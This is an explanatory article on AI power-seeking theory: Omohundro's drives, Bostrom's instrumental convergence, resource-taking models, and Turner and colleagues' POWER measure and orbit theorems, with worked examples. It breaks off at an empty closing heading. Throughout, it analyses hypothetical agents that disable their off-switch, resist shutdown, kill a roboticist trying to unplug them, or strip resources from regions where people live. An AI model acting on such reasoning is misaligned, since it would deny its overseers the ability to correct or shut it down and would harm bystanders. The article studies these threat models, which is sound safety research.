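# Power-Seeking Theorems and Intent: What a Definition of Power Without Motive Can Predict

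## Instrumental goals and side effects before the theorems (2008–2018)

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about agents that choose actions to reach goals. They are part of AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. The best-known comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), in which Turner, Smith and colleagues proved that in many simplified environments, including many where someone can shut the agent down, keeping its options open is the agent's best strategy for most goals it might have. They define power, roughly, as how much an agent could achieve from its position, averaged over many possible goals. An action counts as power-seeking if it leads to a stronger position, whatever the agent's motive.

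The worry behind the theorems is older than the mathematics, and for the first decade people argued about it mostly in terms of goals, reasons and wanting. Whether those terms are useful depends on whether someone predicting what an AI system will do next needs to know if the system sought an outcome or only caused it while pursuing something else.

Suppose a chess-playing robot in a laboratory cuts the wire to its off-switch during the night. It may have done so because it can't play chess without electricity, or because it needed wire to mend its arm and that piece was nearest. Knowing the motive would help the operator predict what the robot will do to a replacement switch. If the robot was protecting its ability to play, it will probably disable the new switch too, but if it only needed wire, the switch is safe until the arm breaks again. Even without knowing the motive, the operator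 has some reason to worry, because most goals are easier to achieve when the off-switch doesn't work.

### Drives and convergent goals

The chess robot comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Such systems would try to improve themselves, guard their goals against alteration, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

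*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) considers a chess robot that someone may try to unplug. The robot's utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are) rewards only winning games of chess. The robot can't win if it is unplugged, so that outcome scores very low, and a robot that maximises its expected score will adopt the subgoal of not being unplugged. If it believes that the roboticist will keep trying, it will adopt the further subgoal of stopping the roboticist permanently, even by killing them, because its utility function has no penalty for murder.

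This requires a particular kind of agent. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. It did not matter to him whether engineers built it from neural networks or theorem provers. He expected such systems to become consistent maximisers because he thought a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would remove faults such as circular preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, and other people can take advantage of him.

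Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, was less sure of this last step. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argued that an agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having somewhat incoherent beliefs. He kept the underlying idea, though, and gave it the name still used today, instrumental convergence. His thesis holds that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* disputes that inference. Bostrom listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that the concept of power plays little explicit role in Omohundro or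 Bostrom, though most of what they list would fit under it.

Omohundro and Bostrom both base their predictions on an agent's motives. Omohundro's chess robot forms the subgoal of staying switched on. Bostrom's agent may place no value on its own survival, but in many conditions it will still care about surviving as a way to get what it does value. He expects this pattern to be more dependable in more intelligent agents because they are more likely to recognise the reasons they have. On this account, a robot that can't connect staying switched on with winning at chess has no motive to guard its switch.

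Bostrom also described limits to the instrumental convergence thesis. Software that can copy itself freely may not need to preserve any one body, so the off-switch on a particular machine might not matter to it. An agent that arrives after its rivals have taken all the resources may have nothing worth acquiring. He claimed to predict only that agents would pursue certain instrumental goals, not which actions they would take to achieve them.

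### Ends, means and foreseen side effects

An end is something an agent pursues for its own sake. A means is something it brings about because it helps achieve an end. A side effect is an outcome that was not part of the agent's reason for acting, even if the agent foresaw it. For the chess robot, winning is the end. The disabled switch is a means if the robot cut the wire to stay on, and a side effect if it cut the wire to repair its arm.

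Jeremy Bentham drew this distinction in 1789, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. He called a consequence directly intentional when the prospect of producing it was among the causes that led the person to act, and obliquely intentional when the person thought it likely but was not moved to act by that prospect. His example was William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot dead on a stag hunt. If Tyrrel aimed at the stag, saw that he was as likely to hit the king, and shot anyway, he killed the king intentionally, but obliquely.

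Bentham cared about this distinction because of its bearing on law and blame, but it also helps predict what an agent will do after a failure. If the arrow had missed both the stag and the king, Tyrrel would have looked for the stag again if he wanted venison, or for the king if he hated him. An agent that seeks an outcome will tend to try another route when the first one fails, while one that merely tolerates the outcome won't, though it may well cause it again by repeating the original act. Later researchers built formal tests of intention on much the same idea.

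A single plan can involve both instrumental goals and side effects. Omohundro's robot breaks into other people's computers to get processing power, so the computers are a means. If one of them was running a hospital, the harm to the patients is a side effect. Much of the damage in these early scenarios is of this second kind. The case of the roboticist who keeps trying to unplug the robot is different, because stopping him is part of the plan.

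### A chess robot in three states

Proving theorems about such stories requires a model of choice over time. The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), and a small version of the chess robot example has all its parts. The robot is always in one of three states.

| State | Action | Where the action leads | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed (playing, switch works) | Play on | Exposed with probability 0.8, Off with probability 0.2 | 1 |
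| Exposed | Disable the switch | Secured | 1 |
| Secured (playing, switch dead) | Play on | Secured | 0.7 |
| Secured | Shut itself down | Off | 0.7 |
| Off | Any | Off | 0 |

The third column is the transition function, which gives the probability of moving from one state to another under each action. The fourth is the reward function, which assigns a number to each state and represents the agent's goal. Here the goal is chess, and Secured has a slightly lower reward than Exposed because the robot spends part of its time watching the wire. Off is a terminal state, meaning no action leads out of it. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state.

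Comparing policies requires a discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At a rate of 0.9, a reward one step away is multiplied by 0.9, a reward two steps away by 0.81, and so on. Earning 0.7 at every step forever then adds up to 0.7 / (1 − 0.9) = 7, which is the value of Secured to a robot that stays there.

If the robot is in Exposed and always plays on, it earns 1 and, with probability 0.8, faces the same position one step later. Its total V therefore satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × V, which gives about 3.57. If it disables the switch instead, it earns 1 and moves to Secured, which has a value of 7, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3. Disabling the switch is therefore the optimal policy, and 7.3 is the optimal value of Exposed, also called its attainable value, which is the most reward the agent could earn starting there.

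Disabling the switch slows the robot's chess but permanently removes the 20 per cent risk. With these numbers, disabling is the better choice whenever a step in Secured is worth more than two sevenths of a step in Exposed. Other numbers reverse the result. With a discount rate of 0.1, the robot gives little weight to anything past the next move, so it leaves the switch alone: playing on is worth about 1.09 and disabling the switch about 1.08. If the goal counts only games against a human who sits within reach of the plug, a step in Secured is worth 0, so playing on is worth 3.57 and disabling the switch 1.

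The reward function contains no term for survival. The off state has a reward of 0 because no chess is played in it. An observer can find the optimal policy without settling whether the robot wants anything or knows what a switch is.

### Resources taken from regions the agent ignores

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with AI risk, considered the arguments up to that time "purely philosophical". Their 2016 paper, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, supplied a formal model, though of resource-taking rather than switches.

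Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent picks an action for each region. It also owns a pool of resources, which can include energy, matter or technology, and divides them among the regions. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and each action returns some quantity of resources to the pool. When the agent halts, it scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores. Only the final states count, so there is no discounting. The agent carries out the feasible plan with the highest total.

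The theorems in "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" concern a region to which the agent is indifferent, meaning that its score is the same whatever happens there. The paper suggests that humans may well live in such a region. An action there is "null" if it produces no new resources. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for the region that returns the resources it uses at every step and produces new ones at some step. The paper's example is solar panels, which only later return the energy used to make them. Read strictly, the definition excludes this example, because each step must return the resources it uses.

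The weakest of the three theorems applies when the agent could add a "cheap lunch" to an optimal plan using only resources the plan leaves idle. In that case, at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region the agent is indifferent to. The original plan is equally good, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent will take those resources.

The next theorem covers resources that the agent can use elsewhere. Suppose the agent can score 10 elsewhere with no outside resources, and 13 with the resources this region would supply. Then every optimal plan takes resources from the region. The last theorem lets the agent care slightly about the region itself. If the state of the region can change the score by at most 2 points, every optimal plan still takes resources there, because 13 is more than 10 + 2. If it can change the score by 4, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent may do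 better by leaving the region alone.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that none of this is mathematically difficult. They add a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields a unit of energy and leaves a permanent X, or spend a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible, with some regions weighted more heavily than others. If it gives one region no weight, and there are enough 0s elsewhere to work on, every optimal plan burns all but at most one of that region's cells. If a plan left two cells unburnt there and a 0 elsewhere, the agent could raise its score by burning one of the two and using the energy to flip the 0. Giving the region some weight doesn't preserve it either, because the agent then turns its cells into 1s or burns them, which its inhabitants probably wouldn't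 want.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares used the model to answer Frank Tipler, who had claimed that resources are so plentiful that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. In the model, however plentiful resources are elsewhere, the agent skips a region only if stripping it would use more resources than it yields. They found that implausible for Earth, where sunlight alone delivers some 10 million joules per square metre each day. They also answered Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall, who had expected intelligent systems to behave ethically for the sake of trade and cooperation. The model allows for that as long as trade yields more than force. The theorems can't settle how often it would, and the reply to Tipler likewise relies on an estimate about the Earth rather than a proof.

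The model's assumptions are strong. The agent finds the best plan without error, and the paper acknowledges that this may have little bearing on what a limited algorithm would discover. Regions affect one another only through the resource pool. The agent also stands outside the world it acts on, which makes the off-switch awkward to represent. One can stipulate that the agent loses every action that has an effect when certain regions enter certain states, and call this death, but the paper describes this device as somewhat ad hoc.

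They call actions in a region the agent is indifferent to "purely instrumental", meaning that the agent takes them only to gain resources for use elsewhere. The term implies a motive, which fits some of their results better than others. When the resources raise the total from 10 to 13, it is natural to call them a means. In the theorem about ties, the total doesn't change, the agent may never use what it took, and the action serves no purpose. The proofs treat both cases alike because they only rank plans by score. In both cases, whatever happens to the people living in the region is a side effect.

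### The charge of anthropomorphism

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument to a line about chess and being turned off that his nine-year-old nephew could follow. He also recalled that some people who heard the argument had stood up, red in the face, to shout at him.

The most common objection was that Omohundro and others were projecting human urges onto machines. The word "drive" invited this objection, which Bostrom had anticipated. He wrote that the word suggests an inner urge that willpower can resist, whereas nobody would speak of a human drive to file tax returns, though filing them serves most people's goals. He also warned against thinking of machines the way people think of a car that "didn't want to start this morning". Omohundro was more open to the objection because he had cited human behaviour as evidence. *AI prediction case study 5*,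 an assessment of his argument, observes that the many humans who have no wish for self-improvement must then count as evidence against him.

Bostrom's clarification answers objections about feelings, but not the more radical objection that machines have no goals in the relevant sense. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, argues that a chess program has goals only under the "intentional stance", which means describing a system as if it had beliefs and desires because the description is useful. On this view, those goals have meaning only within the search space that the programmers defined. A chess program searches over chess moves, so it makes no sense to imagine it acting outside the game to save its own power supply, however much computing power it has.

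In the three-state example, this amounts to removing the row that leads from Exposed to Secured. Without that row, no reward function makes disabling the switch optimal, and the writer is clearly right about ordinary chess programs. The objection is much weaker against Omohundro's robot, which is assumed to act in the physical world and can reach the wire. The writer also considers programs with wider search spaces, and the dispute is really about those. It depends much more on what a system can do and how far ahead it plans than on whether its goals are goals in the full human sense.

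When the theorems appeared, critics were still suggesting that fears of power-seeking simply come from anthropomorphising AI. Turner and colleagues cite Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, Steven Pinker and Melanie Mitchell among the sources for this possibility. They responded by leaving instincts out of their model and asking which actions are optimal for most reward functions. They found a tendency to seek power that comes from symmetries in the environment, chiefly the fact that an agent that stays on can usually reach more outcomes than one that has been shut down.

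## Defining power as attainable value (2019–2020)

To leave instincts out of the model, Turner and his co-authors needed a definition of power that didn't depend on what an agent feels or wants. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), an early version of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, adopted the dispositional view from philosophy, citing Faridun Sattarov's book *Power and Technology* (2019). On this view, power is an ability to achieve a range of goals, and someone can have it without using it. Money is power because it helps with many goals, and handcuffs reduce a person's power because they get in the way of most goals. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner noted that the French word *pouvoir* is both the noun "power" and the verb "to be able to".

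### From one goal to many

The chess robot in Exposed had an attainable value of 7.3, but a robot with another goal would have a different value in the same position. Averaging attainable value over many goals gives a measure of the position itself.

The average requires a distribution of reward functions. The simplest choice draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each set of draws is one possible goal. The highest of n draws averages n/(n + 1), so a single draw averages 1/2, the best of two 2/3, and the best of three 3/4.

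In later versions of the paper, Turner and colleagues use a small environment drawn as dots and arrows. Three positions in it are easier to follow if we think of them as rooms.

- In the dead end, the agent can only stay where it is.
- In the twin rooms, the agent can stay in its room or cross to the other one, where it has the same choice.
- In the corridor, the agent can't stand still, so it must move into the one adjoining room. From there it can stay, or step back into the corridor and return.

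An agent in the dead end collects the same reward r at every step, for a discounted total of r/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount rate. At a rate of 0.9, this total averages 5. An agent in the twin rooms collects the reward of its own room once and the better of the two rewards from then on, so its total averages 0.5 + 9 × 2/3 = 6.5.

The twin rooms come out ahead, as they should, but average attainable value has two faults as a measure of power. It grows without limit as the discount rate approaches 1, so the dead end is worth 50 at a rate of 0.99 and 500 at 0.999. It also includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can't do anything about. The final definition corrects both:

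POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the attainable value of state s and R(s) is its reward, both under one reward function, and E is the average over all the reward functions in the distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward the agent can't influence. The next reward arrives one step later and is discounted by γ, so dividing by γ restores it to full size. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns the infinite sum of rewards into an average per step, which keeps POWER between 0 and 1 if the rewards are.

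With uniform random rewards, the dead end has a POWER of 1/2 and the twin rooms 2/3, whatever the discount rate. For the corridor, let a be the reward of the room and b the reward of the corridor. If a is higher, the agent enters the room and stays there, earning a per step. If b is higher, the agent moves back and forth between the two, earning (a + γb)/(1 + γ) per step after discounting. This exceeds a by γ/(1 + γ) times the difference b − a. That difference, counted as zero when a is higher, averages 1/6, so the corridor has a POWER of 1/2 + γ/(6(1 + γ)).

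| Position | Average attainable value, γ = 0.9 | POWER, γ = 0.9 | POWER as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 5.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Corridor | 5.71 | 0.579 | 0.583 |
| Twin rooms | 6.50 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

An agent with no choices, such as one that has been switched off, has a POWER of 1/2, because the state it is stuck in will, on average, half satisfy a random goal. An agent that can reach any of n states in one step and stay there has a POWER of n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as n grows.

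### Delay and the choice of goals

A state that leads to more destinations does not always have more POWER, because delay reduces it. Turner and colleagues compare a state where the agent chooses immediately between two permanent destinations with one where it must wait a step before choosing among three. The first state has a POWER of 2/3. The second has a POWER of 1/2 + γ/4, which is higher only if the agent is patient enough that its discount rate γ is above 2/3.

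They also prove that if an agent can move from each of two states to the other in one step, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.01 at a discount rate of 0.99. For a far-sighted agent, big changes in POWER therefore come from moves that are slow or impossible to undo, and shutdown is usually modelled as such a move.

The distribution of goals matters even more. In a dead end, POWER is the average reward there. If the distribution gave the dead end a reward between 0.8 and 1 and left the other states unchanged, the dead end's POWER would be 0.9, well above that of the twin rooms, though the agent still couldn't do anything there. The early version of the paper therefore assumes that every state's reward comes from the same distribution, and acknowledges that a sufficiently tailored distribution could favour any part of an environment. The 2021 theorem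 about most reward functions drops the same-distribution assumption.

Tarsney defines power without a distribution of goals. In his simplest version, an agent gains power when it can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could before, and some new ones. This avoids deciding which goals are likely, but it leaves many positions unranked. If outcomes are the rooms where the agent can end up, the definition can't compare the dead end with the twin rooms, because each offers an outcome that the other doesn't. POWER ranks every pair of positions, but the ranking depends on the chosen distribution of goals, which has to be justified.

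### Empowerment, an older measure of options

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues had already introduced "empowerment", a measure of how many options an agent has. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain it by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not to own one. Most people would say yes even if they had no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared.

Formally, empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings, meaning the most information, in bits, that its actions could pass on to those readings. In a deterministic world, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach in a fixed number of steps. If an agent in a maze could be in any of eight squares after five moves, its five-step empowerment is 3 bits. Influence the agent can't sense doesn't count. Salge and colleagues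 treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death.

Turner and colleagues give several reasons for preferring POWER to empowerment. Empowerment requires someone to pick a number of steps, and that choice is arbitrary and ignores the agent's discount rate. In some environments empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never settles on a value as the horizon grows. It also depends only on where the agent can end up, although an agent may care about what happens on the way. They compare an environment where the agent can choose its intermediate and final states independently with one where choosing either determines the other. Empowerment is the same in both, but an agent with a reward at one intermediate state and another at one final state can be sure of collecting both only in the first.

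The rooms show a similar problem. The twin rooms have an empowerment of 1 bit at every horizon. The corridor has 0 bits at one step, because there is only one place to go, and 1 bit at every longer horizon. So beyond one step, empowerment is the same in the corridor and the twin rooms, although an agent in the corridor has less control over where it spends its time.

Turner and colleagues accept that a version based on whole trajectories might fix these cases. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) use such a version in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* and find a different fault. In their example, a robot controls what a person can do over three steps. It can let the person either flip any of seven toggles that nobody cares about or reach any of four goals. The toggles give the person 9 bits of empowerment and the goals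 about 3.7, so a robot maximising the person's empowerment would choose the toggles, and the person would achieve none of the goals.

POWER avoids this mistake only if the distribution of goals is sensible. If rewards are uniformly random over every state, each arrangement of the toggles is as likely to be rewarded as any of the four goals, so the toggles still score higher because there are so many arrangements. The four goals score higher if only they can be rewarded. Choosing a distribution is an extra burden, but it lets POWER leave out options that are useless to everybody.

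The two measures also have different uses. Researchers have often used empowerment as a motivation, building agents that prefer states with high empowerment and so pursue options for their own sake. Salge and colleagues suggest that evolution may have produced organisms that behave as if they were maximising their empowerment, and they distinguish this from the stronger claim that the organisms compute it. The agents in Turner's theorems instead maximise an ordinary reward function, and an outside observer calculates POWER to describe their position.

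### What makes an action POWER-seeking

An action is POWER-seeking relative to an alternative if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER as those the alternative leads to. Two actions that tie are therefore each POWER-seeking relative to the other, and the interesting cases are those where one action leads to strictly more POWER on average.

If the chess robot's three states get uniform random rewards and the robot is very far-sighted, Off has a POWER of 1/2. In Secured, the robot can stay on or shut itself down, so it gets the higher of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. In Exposed, it can't play on forever, because at every step it has a 20 per cent chance of ending up in Off. In the long run it also has to choose between Secured and Off, so the POWER of Exposed is close to 2/3 too. Disabling the switch leads to Secured, with a POWER of 2/3, while playing on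 leads to Exposed with probability 0.8 and to Off with probability 0.2, for an average of about 0.63. Disabling the switch is therefore POWER-seeking compared with playing on.

That calculation doesn't depend on why the robot cut the wire. The robot may have wanted to stay on or to mend its arm, tossed a coin, or caught the wire with a wheel by accident. If the same states follow with the same probabilities, the action has the same status. The robot doesn't need to believe that the wire affects its power supply, want the options it has gained, plan to use them, or represent power internally. The definition applies to foolish actions as well as optimal ones. Intent is a separate question, with its own formal tests.

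The word "seeking" is therefore misleading, both because it suggests a motive and because it suggests that agents head for POWER, which many optimal agents don't. Turner corrected himself on this in December 2019, after the researchers Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy found a problem with his interpretation of one of his theorems. He posted the correction under his username on LessWrong, an online forum where much AI safety research is discussed. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (TurnTrout, 2019) describes someone who can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third. College is still available after trade school, so trade school leaves all three careers open.

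If the person is far-sighted and each career gets a uniform random reward, college has a POWER of 2/3 and trade school 3/4. Yet going straight to college is best for two thirds of goals, those whose best career is one of the two that college leads to. Trade school's higher POWER doesn't help someone who will never want the third career. In an AXRP interview, Turner gave a similar example of an agent that can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot. An upgrade would add that spot, but for most destinations the agent should skip the upgrade and go directly.

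The example ended Turner's hope of a theorem that agents seek out whichever future states have the most power or resources. As he put it, the best course of action depends on where the agent starts. Knowing where POWER is highest is therefore not enough to predict an agent's behaviour. He stood by the proofs, and he still expected most far-sighted agents to stay alive in Pac-Man, where one fatal move rules out nearly every other outcome.

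### Whose uncertainty the average expresses

POWER could naturally be read as the value an agent places on keeping its options open, because its formula closely resembles one that economists use for that value. David Kreps's 1979 paper *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* is about a person who chooses a menu now and an item from it later. Kreps showed that if the person's preferences among menus satisfy certain conditions, they behave as if they were unsure of their future tastes and valued each menu by averaging, over those possible tastes, how good its best item would be. POWER is also an average, over possible goals, of the best an agent could do.

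Kreps's diner doesn't know what they will want, whereas an agent in Turner's theorems knows its reward function from the start and plays the best policy for it. The average over reward functions reflects an observer's uncertainty about which one the agent has. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise explain the distribution of goals in their own framework as the ignorance of a designer or observer, or as a frequency in a population.

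In the careers example, a patient person who will learn which career suits them only after their first school should always go to trade school first, because 3/4 is more than 2/3. Someone who already knows should go straight to college two times out of three. The numbers are the same for both people, but they give only the first a reason to act. For the second, they just describe the position. An agent that knows its goal need not value options beyond those it is going to use.

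Turner and colleagues offered an interpretation in which the agent itself has a reason to care about POWER. Suppose an agent receives a series of tasks drawn from a known distribution, with as much free time as it needs between them. Its best use of that time is to go to the state with the highest average attainable value and wait there for the next task. An AI system that expects instructions it hasn't yet received is in a similar position. A recent restatement of the theory, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), goes further and describes the average as an expectation under the agent's own credences about rewards. That fits an agent waiting for instructions but is a poor description of one that already has a settled goal.

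Once the operator knows the robot's goal, the average includes only one reward function. Suppose the discount rate is 0.9. If the goal is the ordinary chess of the earlier example, disabling the switch leads to a POWER of 0.7 and playing on leads to 0.56. If the robot cares only about games against a human within reach of the plug, disabling the switch leads to a POWER of 0 and playing on leads to about 0.23. Disabling the switch is therefore POWER-seeking for the first goal but not for the second. Because knowing the goal can change the prediction in this way, the average over goals is most useful to an operator who doesn't know the goal.

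### Agents that can't find the best policy

POWER assumes that the agent could find the best policy for any goal. It therefore implies, oddly, that an ordinary person has the power to win the lottery, because one possible policy is to buy the winning ticket. To address this, Turner and colleagues define a variant in an appendix for agents with limited abilities.

Their example has 10 to the power of 10 billion actions. From the start, half of the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. The right side has more POWER because three final states are reachable from it and only two from the left. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random would practically never find the two rare actions, so going right would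 seem to it to always lead to the fifth state.

The variant replaces the best policy for each goal with the policy the agent would actually follow, given what it knows. A function called pol takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns that policy, and the rest of the calculation is much as before. With uniform random rewards and a discount rate close to 1, the POWER of the starting state rises as the agent learns:

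| What the agent knows | What it can choose between | POWER at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | Nothing | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | Three final states | 3/4 |
| Everything | All five final states | 5/6 |

An agent that hasn't found the rare actions has a POWER of 2/3 on the left and 1/2 on the right, so going left is its POWER-seeking action. For an agent that knows everything, the POWER-seeking action is going right. An agent can therefore gain power by learning, without moving.

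The variant depends on something inside the agent, since pol reflects what the agent has learned, but it doesn't require the agent to want power or have a concept of it. Turner said in the AXRP interview that an agent won't carry out plans for gaining power that it can't conceive of, even if those plans exist and would serve its goal. The original definition would count options that such an agent doesn't know it has.

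Later work on human power, which also bears on how AI systems should treat people, starts from what people would actually achieve. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a way for a robot to measure a person's power. For each goal the person might have, the robot estimates the probability that they would achieve it, given how it expects them and everyone else to behave. It combines these probabilities into a single figure in bits. A person certain to achieve whichever of eight goals they chose would have 3 bits of power. If they had no idea how to achieve any of them, those goals would add nothing, even if a perfect planner in their place could achieve all eight.

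## The 2021 theorem: why most reward functions favour staying switched on

It is hard to say what agents "tend" to do, because a distribution of goals can be tailored to favour any state, even shutdown. In the 2021 version of their paper, presented at NeurIPS, Turner and colleagues found a way to describe such tendencies without assuming that every state's reward comes from the same distribution. They start from any goal, rearrange its rewards among the states, and count how many of the rearranged goals favour each option.

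### Counting rearranged goals

Suppose an agent can end up in one of three states and stay there: Off, a library or a garden. It is far-sighted, so only the reward of its final state matters. If its goal gives a reward of 9 to Off, 4 to the library and 1 to the garden, it shuts itself down. There are six ways to assign these numbers to the three states.

| Off | Library | Garden | Where the agent ends up |
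|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 1 | Off |
| 9 | 1 | 4 | Off |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | Library |
| 1 | 9 | 4 | Library |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | Garden |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | Garden |

The agent shuts down under two of the six reward functions and stays on under the other four. These six are the orbit of the original reward function, meaning all the reward functions you can get by rearranging its rewards over the states. Any three different numbers would give the same count, because only their order matters.

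When some states have the same reward, the orbit contains fewer arrangements. If one state has a reward of 1 and the other two have 0, there are three arrangements, and two of them favour staying on. If two states have a reward of 1 and one has 0, there are again three arrangements. In two of them Off ties with another state for the best reward, and in the third Off has the worst. Ties count for neither side, so one arrangement favours staying on and none favours switching off.

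Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the members of the orbit, and they use it to define "most". Let f and g be two quantities that depend on the agent's goal, such as the POWER of two different states. Then

f ≥most g if, in every orbit, at least as many members make f > g as make f < g.

An even split satisfies this definition, so "most" here is weaker than the everyday word. Turner and colleagues also prove in many cases that the converse, g ≥most f, is false, which means that in at least one orbit, f exceeds g for more reward functions than g exceeds f.

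An observer who doesn't know the agent's goal can rearrange a whole distribution of reward functions in the same way. If the states' rewards are independent and identically distributed, rearranging the states changes nothing, so the orbit has only one member and the inequality must hold for it. If the observer knows the goal, the distribution puts all its probability on one reward function. The results therefore cover individual goals as well as uncertainty about goals.

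### One set of options inside another

In the example, more reward functions favour staying on because there are more states where the agent is on than where it is off. To prove the general result, Turner and colleagues need a precise definition of when one set of options is at least as large as another.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* describes each policy by a list with one number per state, called a visit distribution. Each number is the total time the agent spends in that state, with later steps discounted. At a discount rate of 0.9, an agent in the dead end from the earlier example spends a discounted total of 10 steps there and none elsewhere. The agent's total discounted reward is the sum of each number multiplied by that state's reward. The options available from a state s are the set of these lists, written F(s).

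One set of options contains a copy of another if we can swap the names of some pairs of states so that every list in the smaller set becomes a list in the larger one. For example, an agent in the corridor can enter the adjoining room and stay there, or go back and forth. An agent in one of the twin rooms can cross to the other and stay there, go back and forth, or stay where it is. If we swap the corridor with the twin room where the agent starts, and the adjoining room with the other twin, both of the corridor's options become options in the twin rooms. The twin rooms have one option left over, which is staying put.

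Proposition 6.6 turns this into a result about POWER. If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then at every discount rate

POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ).

The copy can leave out any option in F(s′) that is not strictly best for any reward function and discount rate. Going back and forth between the twin rooms is such an option, because staying in the better room is always at least as good. If s has an option outside the copy that is sometimes strictly best, the converse is false at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. Staying put in the twin rooms is such an option, so the twin rooms do strictly better than the corridor.

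The proposition compares only two states at a time. For most reward functions, a twin room has at least as much POWER as the room next to the corridor. For most reward functions, the room next to the corridor has at least as much POWER as the dead end. These need not be the same reward functions, so it doesn't follow that most of them rank all three states in that order.

### The swap that proves it

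The proof matches every reward function that favours the smaller set of options with one that favours the larger. Suppose the larger set, B, contains a copy of the smaller set, A. Let A(R) be the most the agent can earn from A under the reward function R, and let B(R) be the most it can earn from B. Let R′ be R with the rewards of the paired states swapped.

Suppose R favours the smaller set, so A(R) > B(R). After the swap, the copy of A inside B is worth exactly what A was worth before, so B(R′) is at least A(R). Meanwhile A is now worth what its copy used to be worth, and since that copy is part of B, A(R′) is at most B(R). Putting these together gives

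B(R′) ≥ A(R) > B(R) ≥ A(R′),

so R′ favours the larger set. Two different reward functions can't turn into the same one, because repeating the swap recovers the original. Every member of the orbit that favours the smaller set therefore has its own partner that favours the larger set, and the larger set can't lose the vote.

For example, let A be Off, with a reward of 0.9, and let B be three rooms with rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. The agent shuts down because Off has the highest reward. If we swap the rewards of Off and the first room, Off has 0.2 and the first room has 0.9, so the agent goes to the first room. The chain of inequalities here is 0.9 ≥ 0.9 > 0.5 ≥ 0.2.

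The matching doesn't work in the other direction. Suppose Off has a reward of 0.2 and the rooms have 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5, so the agent goes to the second room. Swapping the rewards of Off and the first room leaves the second room the best, so both reward functions favour staying on. Because of pairs like this, more reward functions favour staying on than switching off.

### From states to actions

Proposition 6.9 applies the same idea to a choice between two actions, a and a′, at a state s. If the options that begin with a contain a copy of those that begin with a′, two conclusions follow, each under its own condition.

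- If the agent can't return to s after taking a′, then for most distributions of goals a leads on average to at least as much POWER as a′.
- If the agent can reach the states that lie beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those actions at s (or an action with identical effects), then P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ), where P is the probability that the action is optimal.

Both hold at every discount rate. If *a* also offers an option that the copy doesn't cover and that is sometimes strictly best, both converses are false at discount rates strictly between 0 and 1.

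Turner and colleagues suggest that, by this proposition, a robot crossing a room with a vase in it will tend not to break the vase straight away, even if the robot doesn't care about vases, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options.

Both propositions are limited because a copy must match exactly, including its timing. At a discount rate of 0.9, an agent in the dead end spends all 10 of its discounted steps in one state. An agent that starts in the corridor and settles in the adjoining room spends 1 in the corridor and 9 in the room. Renaming the states can't turn a single 10 into a 1 and a 9, so the corridor doesn't contain a copy of the dead end. Most realistic ways of avoiding shutdown involve a similar delay.

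### Where far-sighted agents end up

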